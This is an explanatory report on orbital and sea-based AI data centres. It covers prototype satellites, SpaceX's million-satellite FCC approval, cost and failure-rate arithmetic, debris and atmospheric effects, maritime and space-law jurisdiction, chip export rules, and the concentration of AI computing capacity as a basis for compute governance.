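| | Separate parts | Integrated panels | Tethered chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per craft | 175 kW (SpaceX's plan) | 16 MW | 2 or 20 MW |
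| Mass per kW of computing | 34–59 kg (Turyshev) | 9 kg | 5 kg |
| Internal network | Lasers between satellites | Copper wires | Optical fibre |
| Evidence | Small satellites in orbit | Design | Design and simulation |

The designs cannot be ranked fairly by mass, because Turyshev works from the range of existing hardware, while the other two teams assume parts that have yet to be developed. The two larger designs have an advantage in networking, since wires and fibres do not need aiming. One integrated craft would have as much computing power as about 90 of SpaceX's satellites, but both teams intend their designs for inference only.

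### What has worked in orbit?

Starcloud's first satellite weighs 60 kg and carries five Nvidia GPUs, one of them an H100. The company says it trained a language model on the works of Shakespeare and ran one of Google's models (Observer, *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center*, 2026). *Space-CIM* (2026), a study of chips for satellites, counts this as the first use of an H100 in space. The satellite shows that a modern data centre GPU can survive launch and do useful work. But a model that small needs little computing, so the result is weak evidence that the chip could run at full power for years.

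Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Infrastructure in Space*, found that another satellite, the Chinese BUPT-1, could not use all of its computing capacity because of heat and limited energy. While running a model that handles images and text, the system had to pause because of heat and then recover its unfinished work. A chip's rated speed therefore overstates what a satellite can deliver over a whole orbit. The team also updated software remotely on a different satellite without errors, which matters because no technician can visit.

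Networking between satellites is at an earlier stage. In November 2026 the start-up Sophia Space announced that its software had joined six small processors on two satellites into one network over a laser link, according to Mediasat's *Sophia Space links processors on two satellites into an orbital network* (2026). The company plans to test its own integrated panels, which resemble those of Gaalema and colleagues, in 2027. Starcloud has ordered laser terminals that carry up to 25 Gb/s over 4,000 km, a four-hundredth of the speed in Google's design.

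Google launched a Suncatcher prototype in October 2026 to test its TPUs in orbit. The prototype should soon show whether the cooling works, but the radiation results will take longer. If the beam tests were right, each chip will have a silent error only about once every six weeks, so a satellite with a few chips will need many months to confirm the rate.

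## Would orbital data centres be cheaper, and who is building them?

In 2026 three US companies asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio links, for permission to launch a total of more than 1.1 million data centre satellites. About 17,000 satellites of all kinds are operating today. At current launch prices, computing in orbit would cost far more than computing on land. Cheaper rockets would solve only part of the problem, because most of the money spent on an AI data centre goes on chips, which cost the same wherever they run.

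### Who has applied, and who has launched?

SpaceX made the largest request. On 30 January 2026 it applied for up to a million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). The FCC conditionally approved the network, Starmind, on 25 November. It rejected petitions, described in the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026), from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society.

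The FCC approved orbits only up to 1,002 km. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026) reports that SpaceX must file another application, with a final debris plan, before it uses orbits above 600 km. To keep the authorisation, it must also have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world* adds that the FCC's approval covers only backup and emergency radio links, because the satellites would normally communicate by laser.

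SpaceX may never launch a million satellites. Operators often seek approval for more satellites than they intend to use, as Daily Sabah's *SpaceX's Starmind* points out. SpaceX once applied for 42,000 Starlink satellites but has just over 11,000 in space.

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. In its May filing, it expected to begin deploying the satellites as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. But it also told investors that the technology was unproven and might not be commercially viable. The timeline for launching 100 GW of computing a year, it wrote, "may be difficult or impossible to determine" (quoted by van Berkel). Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so these warnings are weak evidence that the plan will fail. Still, they are more cautious than Elon Musk's estimate that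 space will be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years.

*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) lists the main rivals, including the Chinese company Adaspace, which launched its first satellites in May 2025. China's main state-owned space contractor also has a five-year plan for data centres in orbit.

| Operator | Planned satellites | Latest known status |
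|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1,000,000 | FCC approval in November 2026, first launch expected from 2028 |
| Starcloud | 88,000 | Applied to the FCC by March 2026, first test satellite launched in November 2025 |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 | Applied to the FCC by March 2026, still waiting in November |
| Adaspace | 2,800 | First 12 launched in May 2025 |
| Google | 81 in its example design | Launches proposed as early as 2027 (as of March 2026) |

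### Musk's million tonnes

Musk has described the plan in one line of arithmetic. If SpaceX launches a million tonnes of satellites a year, and each tonne supplies 100 kW of computing, then

1,000,000 tonnes × 100 kW per tonne = 100 GW a year.

The multiplication is right, but both inputs are far from anything SpaceX has done.

SpaceX's latest Starlink satellites weigh about 2,000 kg. Van Berkel estimates from the area of their solar panels that they produce around 100 kW, or 50 kW per tonne, and gets the same ratio for the previous model. Other estimates for the latest model are as low as 60 kW, or 30 kW per tonne. Some of this power runs the satellite itself, and a Starlink satellite does not carry racks of AI chips or the radiators to cool them. Turyshev estimates that a data centre satellite would weigh 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt, which is 17 to 29 kW per tonne. Musk's target of 100 kW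 per tonne is twice the highest estimate for a satellite that has flown, and three to six times Turyshev's estimate.

The satellites may also end up heavier than the published design, because they may need larger radiators. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that each satellite would span 70 to 75 metres and have 110 m² of radiator. To shed even the average load of 175 kW, a radiator of that size would have to run at about 80°C, hotter than current chips can easily tolerate.

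The number of launches is the other difficulty. If each Starship carries 100 tonnes, launching a million tonnes a year would take 10,000 flights, or 27 a day. In 2025 SpaceX launched 12 to 16 of its smaller Falcon rockets a month. Matching the 1,246 MW of Colossus 2 would take about 12,500 tonnes, or 125 flights, at Musk's ratio. At 40 kg per kilowatt, in the middle of Turyshev's range, it would take about 50,000 tonnes, or 500 flights.

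Even the FCC's deadlines imply a slower build-out than Musk's. A million satellites with 175 kW of computing each would provide 175 GW. SpaceX would have to build fastest in the last two years, adding 250,000 satellites, or about 44 GW, a year. Satellites in low orbit last about five years, so keeping a million in service would then require replacing 200,000 a year, or nearly 550 a day.

### How much could orbit save?

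Electricity is only about 7% of the annual cost of a large AI data centre on land, so free sunlight saves relatively little. A satellite saves somewhat more by not needing a building, land or a substation. Based on Epoch AI's figures, 1 GW of IT power on land costs roughly the following each year.

| | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Servers and network equipment ($26 billion × 0.24) | $6.2 billion |
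| Building, land and utility works ($12 billion × 0.13) | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $8.4 billion |

Moving to orbit can replace only the costs in the second and third rows, which come to about $2.2 billion a year. Even if building and launching the satellites were free, computing in orbit would still cost three-quarters as much as on land.

Real satellites have to fit within that $2.2 billion. They also wear out sooner than buildings. If a satellite lasts about as long as its chips, the factor for spreading its cost over its life is 0.24, as for servers. The operator can then spend $2.2 billion ÷ 0.24, or about $9 billion per gigawatt, on everything except the chips. This is $9,000 per kilowatt, so

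break-even price per kg = $9,000 ÷ kg per kilowatt.

The price per kilogram has to cover both building the satellite and launching it. That price is $900 at Musk's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt, and $225 at 40 kg per kilowatt. Turyshev puts the list price of a dedicated Falcon 9 launch alone at around $3,400 per kilogram.

Failures make the sum harder. On land, a technician can replace a broken part and keep the rest of the rack. When a satellite dies, its owner loses the chips as well. Turyshev shows that if a fraction λ of satellites fails each year during a planned life of T years, each unit of computing costs more by a factor of

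λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT)).

Losses of 10% a year over five years multiply the cost of servers by 1.27. This adds $1.7 billion a year to the $6.2 billion for servers, which is most of the expected saving from orbit. The table gives the break-even price per kilogram for different weights and failure rates.

| Satellites lost per year | 10 kg per kW (Musk's target) | 20 kg per kW (latest Starlinks) | 40 kg per kW (Turyshev) |
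|---|---|---|---|
| None | $900 | $450 | $225 |
| 5% | $500 | $250 | $125 |
| 10% | $150 | $80 | $40 |

The table makes orbit look slightly worse than it should, because some servers on land also fail permanently. In other ways it makes orbit look better, since it leaves out ground stations, insurance and the chips' idle time between manufacture and launch. The 10% is one of Turyshev's illustrative figures, and nobody has yet measured the failure rate of a fleet of data centre satellites.

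### Why do the published estimates disagree?

The three main estimates compare different things. Google's researchers (Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) compare the cost of launch with the cost of electricity. They think launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, at which point launching a kilowatt of computing would cost roughly as much per year as powering it on land. Using the Starlink figure of 20 kg per kilowatt, launch would cost $4,000, or $800 a year over five years, while a kilowatt of computing on land uses about $600 of electricity a year. This comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite and the cost of the buildings it would replace.

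Turyshev includes both. He compares the cost of building and launching a satellite with the cost of a land site's buildings, power and cooling equipment, which he puts at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. He leaves out the chips, since both sides need them. If the satellite weighs 40 kg per kilowatt, orbit breaks even when building and launching it costs $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. The lower figure is close to the $225 in the table above. The upper figure applies only if land infrastructure costs $40,000 per kilowatt, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of $12,000.

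Van Berkel's figures look the most favourable to orbit. Using Musk's targets of 10 kg per kilowatt and a launch price of $200 per kilogram, he calculates that launching 1 GW would cost $2 billion. He calls this modest beside the $35 to 60 billion that a 1 GW data centre costs on land. But much of that money buys chips, which an orbital data centre would also need, and Van Berkel doesn't include the price of the satellites. His calculation shows that launch would no longer be the main expense if both targets were met, but it doesn't show that orbit would be cheaper.

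Google's $200 per kilogram is a price for launch alone, while Turyshev's $250 to $1,000 has to cover the satellite as well. If launch cost $200 per kilogram, an operator whose satellites weigh 40 kg per kilowatt would have only $25 per kilogram left to build them, even without any failures.

### Could orbit be worth the extra cost?

Supporters of orbital data centres answer that the comparison assumes a company can build on land, despite local bans and long waits for grid connections. If shortages and restrictions doubled the cost of buildings and utility works, every price in the first row of the table would rise by about 70%. Delays are also expensive, because leaving finished equipment without power for three months costs about $2 billion per gigawatt, nearly as much as orbit could save in a year.

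This argument will be stronger once satellites are mass-produced, because each launch would then add capacity without a new dispute over a site. It carries little weight for now, because SpaceX expects its first satellites in 2028 at the earliest, whereas Colossus 2 reached 946 MW less than 16 months after work began.

Launch prices may well fall. Van Berkel credits the Falcon rocket's reusable first stage and many flights with cutting prices to about a tenth of the earlier trend. SpaceX also pays its own costs rather than the list price. It designed both stages of Starship to be reusable, but reusing both is not yet routine. The Los Angeles Times reports that on a recent flight the launch tower caught the returning ship, but the booster exploded.

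Mass production should make the satellites cheaper as well, and SpaceX has more experience of it than anyone. At 40 kg per kilowatt, every $100 off the combined price per kilogram saves $4,000 per kilowatt. Lighter satellites help even more, since a satellite with half the weight can cost twice as much per kilogram and still break even. SpaceX could plausibly reach the upper left of the table, but only if it both met its weight target and lost few satellites. It has not yet flown a data centre satellite.

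### Debris, pollution and the night sky

None of these estimates includes the cost of the effects on other people. The European Space Agency counted more than 231 million pieces of debris between 1 mm and 10 cm across in orbit in February 2026, according to Daily Sabah. Marcy calculates that a 1 kg piece that hits a satellite in a near-polar orbit at 10 km per second releases 50 million joules, about 17,000 times the energy of a rifle bullet. Such a collision can produce thousands of fragments, which may hit other satellites and start a chain reaction.

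SpaceX says it will test each satellite in a low orbit before raising it, steer around other objects and bring old satellites down over the oceans. The FCC accepted its plan for orbits below 600 km. The plan's weak point is satellites that stop responding. Hugh Lewis of the University of Birmingham warns that a 1% failure rate could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit each year. If SpaceX launched 200,000 replacements a year, 1% would be 2,000. Dead satellites also stay up longer in higher orbits, where the air is thinner.

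Old satellites burn up when they come down, and their aluminium turns into fine particles high in the atmosphere. Van Berkel cites a simulation by US government scientists in which 10,000 tonnes a year warmed parts of the upper atmosphere by 1.5°C but also weakened the springtime ozone hole. At Musk's ratio, a million Starmind satellites would weigh 1.75 million tonnes, and about 350,000 tonnes would burn up each year, 35 times the amount in the simulation. Researchers at University College London estimate that combined emissions from launches and re-entries could rise to between 70 and 150 times their present level.

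The FCC called the concerns about re-entry "speculative and not supported in the record" and said that launch emissions were outside its remit. Conley reports in *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* that critics consider the approval unlawful because no environmental review came first. The effects of re-entry are uncertain because nobody has burned up satellites on this scale, which is a reason to study them before the fleet grows. SpaceX's application did not contain enough information for the London researchers to study them properly.

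Marcy's alarming estimates for the night sky are for a different design, with solar arrays 4 km across that each generate 5 GW. One array would look nearly as wide as the Moon and about 100 times brighter than the brightest stars, and it would be visible for an hour and a half after sunset and before sunrise.

SpaceX's satellites are much smaller than Marcy's giant arrays. Today's Starlink satellites, with about 105 m² of panels, are just too faint to see with the naked eye. A Starmind satellite with 250 kW of solar power would need roughly 600 m². If brightness grows with area, as Marcy assumes, it would be about six times as bright, enough to see from a dark place. A million of them would have as much panel area as about 40 of Marcy's arrays, spread over the whole sky.

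IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) reports the American Astronomical Society's concerns, which include stray radio signals and waste heat that hides faint objects from infrared telescopes. Radio astronomers have already detected unintended signals from Starlink satellites. SpaceX has promised to coordinate with the US National Science Foundation. The FCC considered this promise enough, but the society objects that the licence does not require coordination.

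### Which uses could come first?

The first useful jobs are probably ones where the data are already in space. A satellite that photographs the Earth can discard cloudy images on board and send down only the useful ones. This saves scarce time on the link to the ground, so the onboard computer can be worthwhile even if the same chips would be far cheaper to run on land. Turyshev ranks this use first. He ranks computers on communications satellites second, because the operator has already paid for the power, lasers and ground stations. Those computers could route traffic or store popular files.

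Running AI models for people on Earth comes later, and cost is a bigger obstacle than communication. Turyshev calculates that a 1 MW satellite with a 200 Gb/s laser could exchange about 15 gigabytes with the ground for each kilowatt-hour of computing, after allowing for clouds and time out of sight of a ground station. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's Rubin chip uses 0.213 joules per token, so a kilowatt-hour would produce about 17 million tokens, or less than 100 megabytes of text. Chatbots would therefore use under 1% of the link's capacity. Orbit is a poor fit for jobs that keep reading large files stored on Earth, but a better one for long simulations that need little data.

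Inference in orbit may be technically practical, but customers will not pay more for answers computed there. SpaceX's first Starmind satellites will be the best test of whether it costs more than inference on land. The costs would be roughly equal if the satellites weighed 10 kg per kilowatt, cost less than $500 per kilogram to build and launch, and fewer than 5% failed each year. If they weigh closer to 40 kg per kilowatt, or if 10% fail each year, orbit will remain more expensive even with launches at $200 per kilogram, unless building on land becomes much harder than it is now.

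## Which state governs a data centre at sea or in orbit?

Almost every data centre at sea or in orbit is under the legal authority of at least one state. The coastal state governs data centres near its coast, the flag state governs those on ships far out at sea, and the state that registered the satellite governs those in orbit. A company that leaves land can avoid zoning boards, water permits and queues for the grid, but national law is much harder to avoid.

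### Distance from the shore

The Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982) divides the sea into zones. A zone's width is measured from the baseline, normally the low-water line along the coast. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts most of these rules as customary law.

| Zone | Distance from the baseline | Who governs a data centre there |
|---|---|---|
| Internal waters and ports | Landward | The coastal state |
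| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) | The coastal state |
| Exclusive economic zone | Up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) | The coastal state, if it is an installation or produces energy |
| High seas | Beyond that | The flag state, if it is a ship |

Foreign ships may cross the territorial sea, but their passage must be "continuous and expeditious". A ship that anchors there to run AI models is not passing through, so it needs the coastal state's permission.

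HiCloud's undersea data centre at Lingang is 10 km from shore, well within China's territorial sea, so Chinese law applies to it much as it would on land. A state with an indented coast may draw its baseline further out, between headlands and islands. That could put the Lingang site in China's internal waters, but Chinese law would still apply. A barge or converted ship at a quay is also subject to the law of the port's country, whatever flag it flies.

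Ships can sail freely through the exclusive economic zone, but the coastal state controls its economic use. Under Articles 56 and 60 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the coastal state has sovereign rights over energy from water, currents and winds. It alone can authorise artificial islands and economic installations, and it has exclusive jurisdiction over them, including on tax, customs and safety.

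A wave-powered platform like those Panthalassa is developing would therefore need the coastal state's consent anywhere within 370 km of the baseline. The company might argue that a free-floating platform is a ship, not an installation, but the coastal state also controls the production of energy from the water.

No state can claim sovereignty over waters more than 370 km from the coast. Under the convention's rules for these waters, reproduced in IMOA's *Section 1. General Provisions*, states are free to build installations, and a ship is normally subject only to the state whose flag it flies. If a country registered a wave-powered platform as a ship, that country's law would apply. The convention has few rules for a platform on the high seas that does not count as a ship.

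A ship must have a "genuine link" with its flag state, but the convention does not define the term. Many owners choose a flag of convenience, registering in a country with low fees and light rules. Flag states must keep a register and make sure their ships are seaworthy and properly crewed. *Ship Registration*, a legal textbook, warns that enforcing flag states' responsibilities "presents considerable difficulties". If another country suspects that a flag state is neglecting its duties, it can report the facts to that state, which must then investigate.

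### Who is responsible for a satellite?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the most important of the three UN space treaties relevant to a data centre in orbit (United Nations, 2002). It bars states from claiming any part of space as territory, but gives them authority over operators and objects. Under Article VI, a state is responsible for what its companies do in space and must authorise and continually supervise them. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it.

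JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) assigns the duty of supervision to the launching state. The Outer Space Treaty assigns it to the "appropriate" state, a term the treaty does not define. The difference could matter for a company based in one country that launches from another, but it hardly matters for SpaceX's planned network, because SpaceX is a US company and launches from the United States.

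The Liability Convention of 1972 sets out when a satellite's launching states must pay for damage it causes. A launching state is one that launches the satellite, arranges for someone else to launch it, or provides the territory or facility for the launch, so one satellite can have several. They must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft even if nobody was at fault, but for damage to another satellite only if they were at fault.

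The space treaties define damage as death, injury, harm to health or loss of property. *In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026) points out that these treaties were designed for physical damage, while an orbital data centre is more likely to cause data breaches, outages or lost files. A launching state therefore has a financial reason to check that a satellite will not fall on anyone, but much less reason to check what the satellite's chips are doing.

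Only a launching state can register a satellite under the Registration Convention of 1975, and if there are several, they must agree on which one will register it. The registering state gives the UN the date and place of the launch and the satellite's basic orbit and "general function". It does not have to report how many AI chips are on board, whose models they run or who the customers are.

### Does anyone review the computing?

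National licences cover more, but they still mostly regulate the satellite rather than its computing. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses the launch and the FCC licenses the radio links. The Journal of Space Commerce's *SpaceX Files Application for Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center System* reports that SpaceX requested orbits and radio frequencies, along with exemptions from the usual deadlines and financial guarantees. None of the FCC's reported conditions covers which models the satellites may train or run.

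The United States regulates what some satellites do. For example, a private company needs a separate federal licence to photograph the Earth, but there is no equivalent licence for training or running an AI model in orbit. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry blog, wants a single regulator for new space activities, with rules that can change as the industry does. Such a regulator could review computing if Congress gave it the power, although the industry wants simpler approval.

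Regulators can also interpret their existing powers narrowly. In 2025 the FCC proposed to exempt space operations from environmental review, arguing that they and their effects occur outside US jurisdiction, according to Morgan Lewis' *For Orbital Data Centers, NEPA Could Be the Next Frontier* (2026). It also asked for comments on whether some space operations fall within US jurisdiction. The proposal is hard to reconcile with Article VIII, under which the United States keeps jurisdiction over every satellite it registers.

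### Which privacy and AI laws apply?

Many privacy laws apply based on whose data a company holds, not where its servers are. Giannoni-Crystal (2026), in *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*, gives the example of a New York law that requires companies to tell residents about data breaches. That law could also apply to data stored in orbit.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company that has an establishment in the EU, offers goods or services to people there, or monitors their behaviour. It also covers ships registered in an EU country, and Giannoni-Crystal argues that the same reasoning applies to satellites.

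Jones Walker, a law firm, argues that privacy law fails in orbit because it depends on location. The firm imagines China and Russia each applying their own laws while a satellite passes overhead. The Outer Space Treaty provides no basis for this, since it gives jurisdiction to the state of registry and not to the countries below. It would also be unworkable, because a satellite at 600 km would cross Germany from north to south in about two minutes. Jones Walker is right that the place of processing becomes uncertain, but the company that holds the data and the people the data is about are still on the ground.

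Processing Europeans' data on a satellite registered outside the EU may count as an international transfer. Lupi and de Sá e Frade note that the safeguards required for such transfers could be hard to apply to automatic processing in real time. The Atlantic Council says it is also unclear who owns the data that orbital data centres process, which could cause disputes if their models produce new insights from it.

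AI laws can also apply because of where a system is offered. The EU's AI Act covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. The proposed EU Space Act would go further. In the version Lupi and de Sá e Frade describe, the main providers of "space-based data" could supply it in the EU only if it came from satellites in the EU's registry. The definition of "space-based data" might not cover a chatbot's answers, and the text of the act may still change.

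The main difficulty is enforcement. Giannoni-Crystal cites a 2024 report for the EU's data protection board, which found that enforcing the GDPR against a company with no property in the EU seems very difficult, if not impossible. When Italy's regulator ordered the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek to suspend its service in 2025, the app disappeared from app stores but the website stayed accessible. The obstacle was that the company had no presence in the EU and did not want to cooperate, a problem that arises even without data centres in space.

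*On-Orbit Data Processing*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, also concludes that existing privacy rules may apply in orbit but that problems of jurisdiction and enforcement limit their effect. It suggests that voluntary standards, contracts and new EU rules could help while there is no dedicated treaty.

### Do chip export rules apply?

US export rules treat the sea and space very differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls on AI chips, defines an export in *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) as sending or taking an item out of the United States "in any manner". That would include towing a platform carrying chips to the high seas or mooring it in another country's waters.

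BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* explicitly excludes launches into space from what counts as an export. eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* contains the same exception in the rules for arms exports. A federal statute quoted in Ground Based Space Matters' *ITAR and the FAA's Exclusive Licensing Jurisdiction* (2020) also includes the principle. SpaceX can therefore launch AI chips from Texas without an export licence for the launch itself.

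The exception does not cover shipping the chips to a launch site in another country, which is still an export. If the chips are already abroad, moving them from one foreign country to another is a "reexport" under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016). The reexport rule is harder to apply to ships, because a ship that leaves a foreign port for the high seas may never reach a second country.

The United States also controls some transfers of satellites after launch. If a US owner transfers the registration, control or ownership of a satellite to someone in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, the transfer counts as an export even if the satellite stays in orbit. For most satellites, a similar transfer to someone in a country without an embargo is not an export under this rule, so a US company could hand some satellites to an owner in a lightly regulated country.

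A foreign customer may not need to own the satellite, because it could rent the chips remotely. The same gap exists for data centres on land. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a bill, passed by the House of Representatives, that would let BIS control remote access to restricted chips. If it became law, the location of the chips would matter much less.

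### Could an inspector get in?

Chinese officials have the legal right to inspect the data centre at Lingang. Somebody would have to raise the sealed module for them to see the servers, but they could more easily examine the cables, the power equipment on the surface platform and the operator's records. A coastal state could also inspect an installation in its exclusive economic zone.

On the high seas, an inspector normally needs the flag state's consent. Without it, or a treaty that gives wider powers, a warship can board a foreign commercial ship only on reasonable suspicion of one of the following:

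- piracy;
- the slave trade;
- unauthorised broadcasting, if the warship's state has jurisdiction over it;
- having no nationality;
- secretly having the same nationality as the warship.

Running a dangerous AI model is not on the list. Ships that a government uses only for non-commercial purposes have complete immunity from other states, so a government could put its own AI data centre on such a ship and refuse every foreign inspector.

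The rule on broadcasting is a useful precedent. It covers radio and television programmes sent to the public from ships or installations on the high seas in breach of international rules. Any state where people can receive the programmes may prosecute the broadcasters, arrest the ship and seize the equipment. States could agree on a similar rule for computing at sea.

Satellites in Earth orbit are even less open to inspection. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets states visit each other's stations on the Moon, on a reciprocal basis and with advance notice, but no such right exists for satellites orbiting the Earth. The best time to inspect a satellite is before launch, when its chips are still in a factory or at the launch site and a government can make access a condition of the licence.

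### Can a company escape regulation this way?

A state can regulate what its companies do in a place it does not own, including orbit. Claims that orbit is beyond regulation often start from the fact that nobody owns it. The Space Review, for example, stresses that orbit is not American territory. Mondaq's *Off World Compute, Earthly Laws* describes the law on satellites as relatively well established after more than 60 years, though states have rarely used its liability rules.

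A data centre in orbit can escape local rules more easily than national ones. A pause on grid connections like the one in Texas would not stop a satellite, and no county board can refuse it planning permission. A national ban on new data centres could still apply to it if lawmakers wrote the ban to cover satellites.

Escaping national law as well would take a much more elaborate plan. Suppose a company moves its headquarters to a small country with no AI rules and buys a launch from Florida. The United States would still be a launching state, and the launch would need a US licence. The small country might also count as a launching state, and it could then register the satellite if the United States agreed, giving the company its flag of convenience.

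The company could look for a launch elsewhere, but few countries can launch heavy satellites, and it would need permission to export advanced American chips to those countries. Satellites also wear out, so a company that lost access to chips or rockets would lose most of its computing within about five years, even if no government interfered with its satellites.

A platform on the high seas is easier to register under a permissive flag than a data centre in orbit, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has no equivalent of the launching state. But the platform depends on a port for spare parts and replacement chips, and its owners, bank accounts and customers are on land, where a court can reach them.

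Ground stations also give states some control over satellite operators, though perhaps only temporarily. Giannoni-Crystal expects that in the near future regulators will find some connection on land, through ground stations, assets or customers. She warns that links between satellites could eventually let operators avoid most of these connections, and that enforcement would then need new legal tools. An operator that sells to the public would still need customers on Earth, and those customers' governments could block payments or penalise businesses that use the service.

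Bloomberg Law's *'Digital Flag State' Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* proposes that a state's jurisdiction over a satellite should explicitly include the data and computing on board. A satellite licensed in the United States would count as US soil for privacy and export control. This would settle many disputes about American satellites, but would not help if the state of registry had weak rules or chose not to enforce them.

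The most serious gap therefore arises when a government wants to protect the operator. A state with its own chips and rockets could run AI systems in orbit for its own purposes, with no foreign customers to lose and no duty to admit inspectors. It could do much the same on its own territory, which other states also have no general right to enter.

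## Who controls the capacity, and what can governments do through it?

Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese company makes almost all the leading chips. A government that can regulate those few firms can influence most of the industry. The United States has used this power mainly to keep advanced chips from China. Until November 2026 Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries, but a new US rule restricts that too.

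### Who makes, owns and uses the chips?

TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

The five large owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone holds about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that capacity comes from chips Google designed.

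Ownership of ordinary data centres is becoming more concentrated too. Synergy Research Group expects hyperscalers' share of all data centre capacity to rise from 48% at the end of 2025 to 67% in 2031. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300 With AWS, Google, Microsoft Owning Over Half* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 58% of hyperscale capacity in 2025, which works out at about 28% of all data centre capacity.

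The companies that develop the best-known models often own few chips. This table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with ownership information from its *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Capacity used, December 2025 | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 H100e | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 H100e | Google |
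| Anthropic | 1,190,000 H100e | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 H100e | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 H100e | SpaceXAI |

The order of the top two is uncertain because Google DeepMind's figure could be between 1.0 and 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. The rest serves other cloud customers, smaller developers and systems such as those that choose advertisements. Rules that covered only frontier developers would therefore miss most AI computing, though Epoch AI thinks the top developers' share may grow a lot within a few years.

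The companies that use a data centre can be different from the one that owns it. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's New Carlisle campus, SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which it shares with its competitor SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor, according to Epoch AI. A regulator would need to deal with both the owner and the tenants of such a site, because the owner controls access to the chips and the tenants know what they are using the chips for.

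### How much do the United States and China have?

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. More recent estimates count what companies own, wherever the chips are. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5%, while the five US hyperscalers and SpaceXAI together owned about 75%.

The 5% leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk tried to count those as well:

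| How Chinese companies get computing capacity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 H100e |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 H100e |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 H100e |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 H100e |
| Total | 2.8 million H100e |

That is about 14% of a world total of 20 million. The 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24%.

The two estimates are closer than they look, because Epoch AI counts only legal foreign purchases and Huawei's chips. In ChinaTalk's figures, those come to 1.16 million H100e, or 6% of the total. The main uncertainty is about smuggling and renting, which companies have reasons to hide. ChinaTalk also reports a separate estimate, based on how much computing Chinese models need, that came to nearly the same total.

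### Why regulate AI through its hardware?

Sastry, Heim and colleagues, several of whom then worked at OpenAI, set out the main case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that computing power is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI also needs, because it can be detected and measured, access to it can be denied, and its supply chain is concentrated.

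A large cluster is detectable because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power, so officials can find out who is able to build a frontier model. Satellite images and permits already provide some of this information. Governments could get more by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs or keeping an international register of chips.

Because chips can be counted and their speed is known, lawmakers can write rules with a number in them. Suppose a law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 that runs at 40% of its peak speed would need

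10²⁶ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.5 million days.

100,000 H100s could reach the threshold in 15 days, and Colossus 2 could reach it in about a day if all its chips worked on one job. A regulator who knows the size of a cluster can tell whether its owner could plausibly reach it.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Because chips are excludable, a government can direct computing capacity towards work it favours, such as safety research, or withhold it from a company that breaks the rules.

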